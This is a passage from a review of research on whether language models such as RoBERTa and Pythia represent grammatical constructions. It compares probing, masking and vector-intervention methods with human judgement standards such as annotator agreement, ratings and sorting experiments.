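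One of the review's categories covers argument structure and constructions, along with relative clauses and the choice between active and passive. In behavioural studies, which measure what models do, accuracy in this category was below average, even after allowing for the model and the language. Accuracy on agreement was above average. On BLiMP, the median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for argument structure. Probing studies, however, reported success about as often for constructions as for easier phenomena. Graichen and colleagues see this mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe is not a reliable sign that the model uses what the probe finds. Some of the mismatch may come from the measures, though, because the review compared behavioural studies by accuracy but probing studies only by whether they reported success, which could hide a real difference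 in probing results.

### Changing the sentence or the vector

An intervention on the input changes the text but not the network. For example, researchers hide *so* in "It was so big that it fell over" and record the probability RoBERTa assigns to *so* in the gap. They then hide *that* as well. If the probability of *so* falls, *that* must have contributed to the first prediction.

In an intervention on internal vectors, researchers keep the text the same and alter the numbers the network computes from it. After "I know that the man liked", a model expects an object such as *him*, but after "I know who the man liked", it expects the sentence to end. Researchers can copy part of a vector from the second sentence into the first. If the model then expects the first sentence to end too, that part of the vector can control the prediction.

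Suppose each method gives a positive result for the ditransitive:

| Method | What the result would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Something in the vectors separates ditransitives from the comparison sentences. | Whether the model uses it to predict words |
| Change to the input | One part of the sentence affects what the model predicts in another part. | Whether the effect comes from the construction or from other links between the words, and how the model represents it |
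| Change to a vector | The altered part of the vector can change the prediction. | Whether the model relies on that part when nobody interferes, and whether other constructions share it |

### Hiding words from RoBERTa

*Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* uses two measures, both based on hiding words from RoBERTa-large. Global affinity is the probability that the model gives to the original word wᵢ when position i is hidden:

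global affinity = Pᵢ(wᵢ | sentence with i hidden).

Local affinity measures how much the word at position j affects the prediction at position i. It compares the model's whole list of probabilities for position i before and after word j is hidden too:

aᵢⱼ = JSD(Pᵢ with i hidden, Pᵢ with i and j hidden).

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averages the two lists P and Q into a third, M, and takes the mean of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of P and Q from M. The result is 0 if the lists are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, at most 1. Suppose the last word of "day after day" is hidden and a model gives it a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.1 when the first *day* is hidden too. If all other words count as a single alternative, the local affinity is 0.53.

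The researchers first returned to the causal excess sentences on which Zhou and colleagues had found GPT-4 unreliable. In "It was so big that it fell over", *so* is obligatory, because "It was very big that it fell over" is ungrammatical. In "I was so happy that I was freed", *very* would also work. A model that has learned the difference should therefore give a hidden *so* a high probability only in the first kind of sentence. RoBERTa did, and a cut-off of 0.78 sorted 272 of 277 sentences correctly (98%). Any cut-off between 0.6 and 0.9 worked almost as well. Of the 11 initial errors, the researchers attributed three to wrong labels and three to invalid sentences. They reviewed only the errors, which could only raise the score, but without the corrections it would still have been about 96%.

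Zhou and colleagues' best probe had reached 86.5% on a similar comparison, using a larger model. So probes can also understate what a model has learned, and simply checking its predictions may reveal more.

The result shows that RoBERTa has learned a restriction on form. To test something closer to meaning, the researchers wrote 31 sentences with more than one *that*, such as "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom". Because the excitement caused the telling, *so* belongs with the second *that*. In all 31 sentences, *so* had its highest local affinity with the correct *that*. This is good evidence that RoBERTa connects the two parts of the construction across intervening words. It is weaker evidence that RoBERTa represents causation, because the result clause normally follows the clause that belongs to the adjective, so a preference for the later *that* might produce the same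 scores.

Because the two look-alike constructions have no obligatory *so*, the researchers compared patterns of local affinity among seven words of each sentence. The 49 affinities together did not separate the two constructions. The researchers then picked the five that differed most, and these did separate them. But they chose and tested the five on the same data, only 40 sentences, which is another case of double dipping, so this result is weak evidence.

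They extended the method to other constructions:

- **Fixed words.** In five of six constructions with a fixed word, including "let alone" and the *way* construction, RoBERTa gave the hidden word a high probability. The exception was *at* in "He kicked at the ball", where other words fit too.
- **Figurative uses.** Many phrases, such as "nuts and bolts", have a literal and a figurative use. In a collection of 50,000 sentences, global affinity separated the two with an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Common phrases may be predictable in either use.
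- **Noun-preposition-noun phrases.** GPT-4 wrote sentences with phrases like "day after day" for 100 randomly chosen nouns, and one researcher rated how natural they sounded. In the 162 best, RoBERTa strongly expected the repeated noun after *upon* and *after*, but less so after *by* and *to*. Linguists consider *after* and *upon* the more flexible prepositions in this pattern. A model that simply copied the nearest noun would have treated all four alike.
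- **Comparative correlatives.** When the researchers hid a comparative in "the X-er, the Y-er", at least 99% of RoBERTa's likely candidates were comparatives in 98 of 99 cases.

The last two results matter most for construction grammar because they concern open slots. In the "day to day" experiments, a probe could do better by learning which nouns are typical. Here the nouns were random, and RoBERTa had to produce the right word itself.

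However, affinity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a construction. In "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer", *hardware* and *hammer* predict each other because of what people buy, not because of a grammatical pattern. In "I saw my favorite band Green Day in concert", hiding *band* hardly affects the prediction of "Green Day", because *concert* is enough to suggest the name. When two cues are redundant, hiding one makes it look irrelevant. The ditransitive has no fixed word to hide, and the method has not shown that RoBERTa treats it as a unit.

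### The same tests on child-scale text

A child probably hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, a tiny fraction of RoBERTa's training text. In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) repeated the tests on eight models from a competition that limits training text to 10 million or 100 million words. The table shows results for the winning design, GPT-BERT, trained on each amount of text. For fixed words and nouns, it shows the average probability the model assigned to the hidden word.

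| Test | GPT-BERT, 10 million words | GPT-BERT, 100 million words | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal excess against look-alikes (AUC) | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| *So* tied most closely to the correct *that* | 87% | 94% | 100% |
| Figurative against literal uses (AUC) | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| *let* in "let alone" | 45% | 95% | 99% |
| *much* in "much less" | 6% | 62% | 94% |
| *at* in "He kicked at the ball" | 11% | 19% | 43% |
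| Noun in phrases like "day upon day" | 18% | 81% | 94% |

The 81% for nouns is impressive because none of those phrases occurred in the model's training text, so the model must have extended the pattern to new nouns. The results for idioms are weaker. For most of the eight models, figurative uses were less predictable than literal ones, probably because the models had rarely or never encountered the figurative ones.

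The larger GPT-BERT learned "let alone" far better than "much less", though the two mean nearly the same. Its training text contains "much less" 765 times and "let alone" 439 times, but only about 100 of the 765 are instances of the construction. Most are ordinary comparisons, as in "John worked much less than Mary". How well the model learns a construction apparently depends on how often the words occur in it and how easily it can be confused with something else.

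These scores concern only the form of "let alone", so they do not contradict the finding that models of this scale fail to learn what it means. The other six models were also weaker, and one trained on 100 million words did worse than chance on causal excess.

Rozner and colleagues report that models with higher affinity scores also did better on the competition's general benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.78. They suggest that knowledge of constructions may help with other tasks. But they had only eight models, and the confound that Agarwal and colleagues describe applies here, because a better model is likely to score higher on both.

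### Moving a gap from one sentence to another

Interventions on vectors can show whether two constructions rely on the same part of the network. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, applied them to seven patterns in which a phrase appears early and leaves a gap where it would normally stand. In "I know who the man liked", *who* is understood as the object of *liked*. Linguists call *who* the filler. Each pattern has a counterpart without a gap:

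| Pattern | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, *know* type | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him. |
| Embedded question, *wonder* type | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him. |
| Main question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him? |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was … | The boy and the man liked him. |
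| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was … | That the man liked it … |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy. |

The method looks for a single direction a in the vector space that carries the difference. Let b be the vector from the sentence without a gap and s the vector at the same position in the sentence with one. If a has length 1, the researchers replace b with

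b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a.

This replaces only the part of b that lies along a. For instance, if a = (1, 0), b = (0.2, 3) and s = (2, 5), the new vector b′ is (2, 3). The model then continues its computation from b′. The researchers adjust a on example pairs until the replacement makes the model expect the clause to end where the sentence needs an object. They do not change the language model.

Boguraev and colleagues ran the experiment mainly on Pythia-1.4B and got similar results with the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions. In one test, they fitted the direction on six patterns and applied it to the seventh. They measured how much the exchange raised the odds of the continuation that suits the source sentence.

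A direction might simply encode "expect a full stop instead of *him*", so they also tested it on sentences that have the same two continuations but no filler, with verbs that either need an object ("some man liked") or don't ("some man ran"). A second control used subject–verb agreement. In single-clause sentences, the effect on the gap patterns was significantly larger than on either control at every position from the filler onwards.

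### Shared mechanisms or separate constructions

The transfer counts against a strong form of the view that models learn constructions one by one. If Pythia stored the seven patterns as unrelated units, a direction fitted to six of them should have no effect in the seventh. The result fits the account of generative grammarians, who derive questions, relative clauses and clefts from one general operation.

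Construction grammarians can reply that a filler with a gap may itself be an abstract construction, since they arrange constructions in networks where specific patterns inherit properties from more general ones. This position is reasonable, but it means the transfer result cannot help decide between the theories. The result does show that a probe score for clefts, for example, may reflect a mechanism that clefts share with questions.

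The details fit neither theory in its simplest form. The direction worked better on patterns from its own training set than on new ones, so part of what it captured was specific to those patterns. It also worked better when the fillers matched in animacy, for example when both were people. The usual account of gaps does not distinguish *who* from *what*, so a fully general rule should not either.

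Frequency also had an effect. Common patterns tended to pass their mechanism on to others, though only weakly, and rare ones tended to benefit. Pseudo-clefts, for instance, gained a great deal. Boguraev and colleagues infer that rare patterns occur too seldom for the model to develop a separate mechanism for them, so it reuses those of similar, more frequent patterns. This resembles the constructionist idea that learners generalise from what they hear most. But relative clauses, the most common of the seven patterns, pass on little, and topicalisation gains little despite being rare. The researchers attribute both exceptions to how much these patterns differ from the others. That is plausible, but with only seven patterns it is easy to find an explanation after seeing the results.

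Transfer was also weak across clause boundaries. The researchers fitted directions on short sentences and applied them to longer ones whose gap lies inside a second clause. The directions worked until the first verb, where the two sentence types begin to differ, then lost most of their effect and recovered only towards the second verb. A purely modular rule should have worked in both clauses. Boguraev and colleagues leave open whether the model has learned human grammar imperfectly or whether the human categories are just as fuzzy.

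These experiments do not cover argument structure. A model might have a general mechanism for gaps and still represent the ditransitive as a separate category. Testing for that category would be harder, because a gap changes the next word, whereas no single word after "Pat baked Chris a cake" shows whether the model has encoded the transfer.

### A probe for generative structure

Probe results can also support generative syntax. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, compared "They seemed to annoy him" with "They wanted to annoy him", which have the same dependency tree. On the generative analysis, *they* in the first sentence starts as the subject of *annoy* and moves to the front (raising). In the second, *they* is the subject of *wanted*, and *annoy* has a silent subject that refers to the same people (control). Many generative linguists also assume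 that control verbs take a larger clause, with an extra layer between *wanted* and *to*.

Kennedy trained structural probes only on dependency trees, so their training data did not include the extra layer. She then ran them on 33,120 generated sentences with six verbs of each kind. The table shows the distances averaged over eight models: two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The largest has about 1.5 billion parameters.

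| Words | Distance in the dependency tree | Probe, raising | Probe, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| they, annoy | 2 | 1.82 | 2.04 |
| they, to | 3 | 2.74 | 2.86 |
| they, him | 3 | 2.76 | 2.98 |
| annoy, him (baseline) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Every distance that spans the supposed extra layer is longer for control verbs, and the baseline is the same, as the generative analysis predicts. However, the difference for *to* was significant in only two of the eight models. Kennedy suspects that *to* carries too little meaning for its vector to reflect the structure well.

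A difference in meaning could produce the same numbers. In the control sentence, *they* refers to the people who want something, while in the raising sentence, *seemed* gives *they* no role. A model that represents who wants what would have different vectors for the two sentences without any extra layer. Kennedy accepts this possibility but argues that syntax and meaning are too closely linked to separate here. A construction grammarian could also describe raising and control as two constructions with different meanings. The study included no intervention, so it also doesn't show whether the models use the difference.

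### Plural features that the model does not use

The clearest evidence that a model can contain information it does not use comes from a simpler phenomenon, subject-verb agreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied it in Pythia-70m, a very small model. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each vector as a short list of active features chosen from thousands. One feature might be active on plural nouns, another just before a plural verb.

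They paired sentences such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". To see whether a feature mattered, they gave it the value it has in the other sentence of the pair and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs. A strength of 1 means the change made the model treat a plural subject entirely as singular, or the reverse.

Altering some of the features that marked plural nouns in Pythia-70m did not affect the verb the model predicted. A probe for plurality could still rely on those features. Likewise, a probe for constructions could rely on features that have no effect on the model's output.

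Conversely, changing a vector can make it look as if the model uses a feature when it normally doesn't. One feature strongly promoted plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov set it to a high value. They then checked its normal values in sentences such as "The dogs that the cat sees", where the next verb has to agree with *dogs*. Its value followed the number of the nearer noun, *cat*, so the model was not using it for this agreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore also require a feature to take clearly different values in singular and plural sentences without intervention. Boguraev and colleagues' directions raise a similar question, because the researchers fitted them specifically to change the model's output.

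Interventions need baselines, just as probes do. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for the features that direct attention from the verb's position back to the subject. They removed 1,024 candidates one at a time, and 11.0% of them weakened the link by more than half. Removing random directions weakened it that much in 11.6% of cases, and they gave up this part of the analysis.

Among the features that did matter, removing a plural feature usually changed the verb more than adding one. For the strongest feature in sentences like "The dogs that the cat sees", the effect strength was 0.64 for removing it and 0.21 for adding it. So Pythia-70m seems to use the singular by default and mark only the plural. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b also mainly marked the plural, although in Llama adding the strongest feature had the larger effect.

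Pythia-70m also divides plurality by meaning. One feature is most active on words for people, such as *teachers* and *farmers*, and another on words for objects, such as *lamps* and *screws*. Another feature helps produce plural verbs only when other words separate the subject from the verb. Linguists describe all of this as one agreement rule. If Pythia handles ditransitives in a similar way, a probe trained on the single label "ditransitive" could succeed by combining several narrower patterns, such as one for giving objects and another for telling people things.

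## Whose judgement counts as correct

In most studies of constructions, researchers score a probe against labels chosen by a linguist or a small team, so the score depends on how reliable the labellers' judgement is. The standard can also come from an algorithm that extracts patterns from text, from experiments on people, or from ratings by many speakers. These standards sometimes conflict.

### Annotators who disagree

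When two people label the same sentences independently, their agreement limits how well a probe can meaningfully score. Suppose that each annotator picks the right one of two labels with probability a, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

Scivetti and Schneider's annotators agreed on the meaning of 84% of the "day to day" phrases that both had labelled. If the annotators were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each was right about 91% of the time, and this figure is almost the same whether there are two, three or four possible labels. A probe that always gave the right answer would therefore match one annotator's labels only about 91% of the time, and a probe that scored 97% would have learned some of the annotator's mistakes. Their probe for meaning identified nearly 80% of each class, so wrong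 labels could account for almost half of its errors.

Annotators with the same training may make the same mistakes, which raises their agreement without making the labels more correct. Agreement also looks high when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each accept 85% of the sentences, they will agree on 74.5% of them by chance. An observed agreement of 86% then gives a kappa of only 0.45.

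Some studies have no second annotator, so nobody can calculate a ceiling for them. Dunn and Eida checked their five clause types by introspection, and a single researcher rated the "day upon day" sentences in Rozner and colleagues' tests. A high score on such labels could reflect either a category that speakers share or one person's way of dividing up English.

### An algorithm's list

Using an algorithm to label sentences avoids disagreement between annotators, because it always gives the same sentence the same label. *CxGBERT* (Tayyar Madabushi et al., 2020) used a list of more than 22,000 patterns that Dunn's algorithm had extracted from text. It searched about 4.6 million Wikipedia sentences for these patterns, then tested whether BERT could tell if two sentences contained the same one, a task on which guessing would score 50%. For example, "We didn't know how or why" and "I just didn't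 realize how it worked" both contain a personal pronoun, *didn't*, a verb and *how*.

| Method | All patterns | Patterns found in 2 to 50 sentences | Patterns found in over 10,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT unchanged, with a classifier on top | 69% | 74% | 55% |
| BERT trained further on 500 pairs | 86% | 89% | 55% |
| BERT trained further on all pairs | 93% | 95% | 73% |
| Context-free GloVe vectors with an LSTM, all pairs | 62% | 69% | 52% |

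The 85% that later papers quote comes from the second row, where the training also changed BERT. With BERT unchanged, as in an ordinary probe, accuracy was only seven points above the GloVe baseline. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues infer that BERT holds the information in its internal layers rather than its output. That is plausible, because 500 pairs cannot include an example of each pattern. But the result measures how quickly BERT can learn the task, and the scores are the best of five runs.

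*Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* objects that no linguist had verified the list, and Li and colleagues also doubt its linguistic validity. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues partly agree. They doubt that construction grammarians would accept some of the patterns found in the most sentences, such as "preposition + *his*", which have a form but no clear meaning.

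BERT did worst on these frequent patterns. It may have learned the real constructions and ignored the accidental ones, or the test may just be harder for frequent patterns, because a pattern like "noun + *-s*" occurs in so many sentences that it hardly distinguishes one pair from another. Choosing between these explanations requires someone to decide which patterns are real, and the algorithm was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

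The team also trained versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia sentences grouped by shared pattern instead of by article. Neither grouping was consistently better on general language tasks. The team took this as a sign that BERT already has the constructional information, but the result would be the same if the patterns carried little information.

### Sorting experiments in other languages

Experiments on people avoid relying on a linguist's opinion of each sentence. Several researchers have repeated the sorting task of Bencini and Goldberg with different speakers and languages. Li and colleagues summarise the results:

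| People who sorted | Language of the sentences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 110 Chinese speakers at three levels of English | English | Beginners by verb, advanced learners by construction |
| 22 German speakers | English | More by construction |
| Italian speakers at two intermediate levels | English | More by construction at the higher level |
| 25 learners of Italian at two intermediate levels | Italian | More by construction, especially at the higher level |
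| 16 people | Spanish | About equally by verb and construction |
| 40 people | German | Mainly by verb, rarely by construction |

Sorting results more likely depend on what stands out during the task than on which constructions people know. Otherwise, German speakers would seem to have learned English constructions but not German ones. The researcher who ran the German experiment suspected that an earlier experiment had influenced the participants. Li and colleagues compared language models with the average of Bencini and Goldberg's two runs, whose results varied with the wording of the instructions, so the human result that the models appear to match is unstable.

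The verb's meaning also affects how people sort sentences. *Roles of verb and construction cues* compared English and Korean speakers on sentences with real and invented verbs. Both groups sorted less by verb when the verb was invented, though the drop was smaller for Korean speakers. People probably use whichever cue is informative, so sorting by verb doesn't show that they don't know the construction.

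### False memories of sentences

Fergus and Goldberg's *False Memory of Grammatical Constructions* tests people's memory instead of asking them to classify anything. It adapts a well-known experiment in which people who have read *nap*, *pillow* and *night* often wrongly remember reading *sleep*. In the paper's first experiment, 159 people each read 12 sentences with the same construction, such as the ditransitive "She rented him an apartment". After an unrelated task lasting five to ten minutes, they took a surprise memory test, in which they had to say which sentences in a new list they had already read.

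People wrongly recognised new sentences with the same construction as those they had read more often than paraphrases such as "She rented an apartment to him", although both used words they had read. They also wrongly recognised ditransitives with *give*, the verb that occurs most often in that construction, more often than ones with *make* or *take*, which are more common in English overall. Across the constructions tested, people wrongly recognised sentences with the most typical word 53% of the time. Another 159 people, who had read only a list of the key words, wrongly recognised the typical word 20% of the time.

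The construction effect is less stable than the typical-word effect. In a second experiment with 148 people, Fergus and Goldberg mixed in unrelated sentences, and the difference between same-construction sentences and paraphrases was no longer significant (p = 0.17). The typical-word effect remained (p = 0.01). A third experiment with 105 people used three constructions at once and new content words, and the difference between constructions was significant again (p = 0.005), though smaller.

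These results support the idea that people store generalisations about constructions, but they allow other explanations. "She gave him a book" is more familiar from everyday life than "She made him a book", and the control group saw isolated words, so it could not rule out familiarity as the explanation. Unlike the ditransitives, the paraphrases also contain *to*, so people may have remembered only the form.

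Fergus and Goldberg tested only constructions that linguists already recognise, so their method has the same gap that Dunn and Eida found in probing. Someone who had read 12 sentences about cooking would probably falsely remember reading a thirteenth, even though cooking is a topic rather than a construction.

### Ratings from a thousand speakers

Researchers can also ask many speakers how much they prefer one wording to another. In *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models*, Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues (2020) wrote 5,000 pairs of sentences like "Ava gave him a book" (the ditransitive, which they call the double-object construction) and "Ava gave a book to him" (the prepositional dative). They used 200 verbs, half of which a linguist had classified in 1993 as allowing both forms and half as allowing only the prepositional one. The 1,011 online participants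 gave 50,136 judgements by moving a slider between the two sentences.

The linguist's classes were right on average, since people accepted the ditransitive more readily with "either form" verbs. But acceptability overlapped substantially between the two classes, and the verbs formed a continuum. A "prepositional only" verb with a pronoun recipient was more acceptable in the ditransitive than an "either form" verb with a long, indefinite recipient. A researcher who trained a probe on the 1993 classes would penalise it for disagreeing with labels that speakers don't share.

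Large samples also give a better estimate of the highest score a model could be expected to reach. Hawkins and colleagues repeatedly split the participants in half and compared how the two halves ranked the verbs. They take the average correlation, 0.95, as this maximum. GPT-2 large (2019) reached 0.73. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences in Language Models* (2025), a model trained on a child-scale amount of text reached 0.50 on a similar measure for the 155 verbs that occur in its training text.

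Hawkins and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the ratings themselves, using linear regression on 1,000 sentences with pronoun recipients. GPT-2's vectors already contained much of the information needed to predict the ratings at the verb, and more after the first object. Some of it had disappeared by the end of the sentence. A probe trained only on the last word's vector may therefore miss a preference that the model encoded earlier.

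### Distances in Pythia-1.4B

In *Meaning-infused grammar*, Rakshit and Goldberg (2025) used the same ratings to test whether a language model's representations are also graded. If constructions have typical and less typical examples, typical ditransitives and typical prepositional sentences should lie further apart than sentences that would sound equally good in either form. They divided the sentences into five tiers, from the 10% with the strongest preference for one form to the 10% with the weakest, and compared the mean-pooled vectors of the two constructions in all 24 layers of Pythia-1.4B.

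One of their measures is the energy distance between two sets of vectors, X and Y:

E² = 2 × (average distance between X and Y) − (average distance within X) − (average distance within Y).

On a number line, the average distance between the sets {0, 2} and {4, 6} is 4. The average within each set is 1, counting each point's distance to itself, so E² = 8 − 1 − 1 = 6. The overlapping sets {0, 2} and {1, 3} give E² = 1, and identical sets give 0.

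For the other measure, Rakshit and Goldberg placed 1,000 random anchor points and assigned each sentence vector to the nearest one. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two constructions' distributions over the anchors. This divergence has a maximum of 0.693 when calculated with natural logarithms.

On both measures, and at nearly every layer, the constructions were furthest apart in the top tier and closest together in the bottom tier. The divergence in the top tier reached about 0.6. The pattern held in Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

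The figure of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a tier contained 250 sentences of each construction, spread evenly over the 1,000 anchors, two random samples of the same construction would score about 0.54, because few anchors would have sentences from both. Pythia's vectors are not spread evenly, so the real baseline is probably lower, but Rakshit and Goldberg don't report one. The missing baseline affects how to interpret the size of the figure more than the order of the tiers.

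A more serious question is whether strength of preference goes along with length or pronouns. Goldberg (2026), in *Lessons from LLMs for Human Language*, gives one example of each construction per tier:

| Tier | Ditransitive | Prepositional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest preference) | Maria asked him some questions. | Michael rented the apartment to a man. |
| 2 | Bob lobbed her a tennis ball. | Alice grumbled something to the woman. |
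| 3 | Juan shuttled the team something. | Juan posted the letter to the man. |
| 4 | Alice threw the woman a book. | Bob transferred the house to her. |
| 5 (weakest preference) | Michael took the woman the blanket. | Maria sold the house to a man who was wearing a hat. |

Both ditransitives in the top two tiers have a pronoun as recipient, and neither prepositional sentence does. This is probably not a coincidence, because Hawkins and colleagues found that people prefer the ditransitive much more strongly when the recipient is short. Sentence length is a less likely explanation, because the examples differ by two words in the top tier and by six in the bottom one, where the constructions were hardest to separate. However, one example per tier is weak evidence.

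Rakshit and Goldberg sorted only the preferred version of each pair into tiers, so the ditransitives and prepositional sentences in the top tier come from different pairs. The ditransitives have verbs like *ask* and recipients like *him*, while the prepositional sentences have verbs like *rent* and recipients like *a man*. The two groups' verbs and recipients are more similar in the bottom tier, so a method that compared only vocabulary might rank the tiers in the same order.

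Rakshit and Goldberg see these differences as part of what makes a sentence typical, and they do not describe a separate control for length or pronouns. The result shows that Pythia's vectors differ more where speakers' preferences are stronger. To show that the model represents the constructions themselves as graded, the researchers could put both versions of every pair into each tier, so that the two groups contain the same words apart from *to*.

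### Could a construction turn out not to exist?

All four standards can show that people or models distinguish two groups of sentences. It is harder to say what would show that a proposed construction does not exist. In *Can Construction Grammar Be Proven Wrong?*, Cappelle (2024) asks this about the English pattern with a verb, a particle and an object, as in "pick up the book" and "pick the book up". He argues that no experiment can verify the general construction behind such sentences, but that linguists can still defend it by reasoning.

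In *Modeling a constructional family without a mother?!*, Cappelle asks whether two related word orders need an abstract "mother" construction above them or a direct link between them is enough. Probing would not settle this, because a linear probe trained on both orders could succeed whether the model had one abstract category or two separate ones. If a probe trained on one order also worked on the other, that would show only that the two share features, which directly linked orders would do too.

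Cappelle also proposes that evidence of speakers knowing some forms without any meaning would count against the theory as a whole. The automatically extracted patterns show why this test is hard to apply. If linguists exclude "preposition + *his*" because it has no clear meaning, or accept any vague function as a meaning, no counterexample can turn up. The best available candidate for a counterexample is the priming effect that Ziegler and colleagues traced to *by*-phrases regardless of their meaning, although they leave open what exactly people store.

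### Which speakers?

Even reliable judgements can differ between speakers. Some people in northern England say "give it me", which most other English speakers reject. Conventions also change over time. Goldberg's counts from Google's book collection show that "aunts and uncles" has overtaken the older "uncles and aunts". A model trained on text from many regions and periods may represent more patterns than any single annotator would accept.

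Speakers of more than one language complicate the idea of a native standard. Barking, Backus and Mos (2022), in *Individual corpus data predict variation in judgments*, compared what German speakers living in the Netherlands wrote with how they judged sentences influenced by Dutch, and linked differences in judgement to each person's usage. Perek and Hilpert (2014) had English and French speakers judge creative German sentences. They hypothesised that the first language affects these judgements, because English verbs can be used in different clause patterns more freely than French ones.

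Register matters too. Hawkins and colleagues tested their models on the ratings and on 2,206 examples from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. GPT-2 large predicted the speaker's choice between the two forms 93.5% of the time, slightly better than an older method that used 14 hand-annotated features. But the conversations contained only 37 different verbs, and *give* accounted for 42% of the examples. The smaller GPT-2 did just as well on the conversations but worse on the ratings. Natural speech contains few of the verbs needed to test a speaker's knowledge of the restrictions.

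### Patterns carried over from English

Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, tested whether models apply English patterns to other languages. French speakers say "Je joue du violoncelle", literally "I play of the cello". Copying the English pattern gives "Je joue le violoncelle", which sounds wrong. Their benchmark, CALQUE, contains 5,583 such pairs in seven languages, about body parts, everyday activities and the senses. They compared the probability of the two sentences in 39 models, using a score that corrects for length and for the frequency of the words:

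score(S) = (log p(S) − log p_words(S)) / n.

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence, p_words is the probability based on word frequencies alone, and n is the number of tokens. A model fails an item when the copied pattern has the higher score.

The labels came mostly from one native speaker per language. In each language, a second speaker also judged a sample of 50 pairs. The table shows how often the two speakers agreed on whether the native form was better, alongside the failure rate of Google's Gemma 4 31B.

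| Language | Agreement between annotators | Kappa | Gemma 4 31B, failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78% | 0.56 | 5% |
| German | 78% | 0.55 | 38% |
| Swedish | 94% | 0.85 | 43% |
| French | 98% | 0.93 | 19% |
| Portuguese | 86% | 0.45 | 57% |
| Japanese | 86% | 0.61 | 46% |
| Chinese | 84% | 0.65 | 37% |

In Swedish, the annotators agreed on 94% of the sample, so unreliable labels cannot explain a failure rate of 43%, but in German they may explain some of the failures. In English, the model seems to beat the ceiling set by human agreement, because it agreed with the first annotator on 95% of the pairs and the second annotator agreed with the first on only 78% of the sample. But human agreement isn't a fair ceiling here, because the annotators could also answer that both sentences were equally good or meant different things, while the model had to prefer one.

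In a separate test in Japanese, models had more trouble rejecting patterns copied from English than patterns copied from the other languages. This suggests that English in particular influences the models, beyond any general weakness in Japanese.

Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this influence from that of translated text in the training data. All 28 English-centred models preferred the Portuguese for "I washed my face", while both annotators chose the Portuguese for "I washed the face". If much of the Portuguese on the web is translated from English, the models may have learned a pattern common in written Portuguese that these annotators reject.

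### Graded constructions or categories

The ratings are the best evidence that constructions are graded. Verbs don't fall into two clear groups, and any half of the participants ranks them in almost the same order. Nakai and colleagues also found that models favoured the native form more strongly where native speakers did. A yes-or-no label hides these differences by giving a sentence that nearly everyone likes the same label as one that half find odd.

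However, average ratings can look graded even when each person's judgement is all-or-nothing. If 60 of 100 people fully accept a sentence and 40 fully reject it, the average is 60 out of 100, the same as if everyone found it slightly better than neutral. Splitting the participants in half would give consistent results in both cases. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that graded ratings are compatible with a categorical grammar, because speakers may differ or several yes-or-no factors may add up.

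A slider can also produce graded ratings when the underlying judgement is not graded. Hawkins and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, in which people rated some odd numbers as better examples of odd numbers than others. They reply that earlier work found grammaticality ratings to be distributed more like ratings from graded control tasks than like those from yes-or-no tasks.

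The strongest reason to keep categories is that preference and membership are different properties. "Ava said him something" sounds bad because listeners recognise it as a ditransitive and *say* does not fit that construction. Rakshit and Goldberg also had no trouble deciding which construction each of their sentences contained, whatever its tier. For clause patterns like these, a probe for the category and a probe for the strength of preference test different kinds of knowledge, and a model could have only one of them.

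The "day to day" phrases were easy to identify by their form, but the annotators sometimes disagreed about what they meant. If some of those phrases really are ambiguous, assigning each one to a single category creates errors that no probe can avoid.
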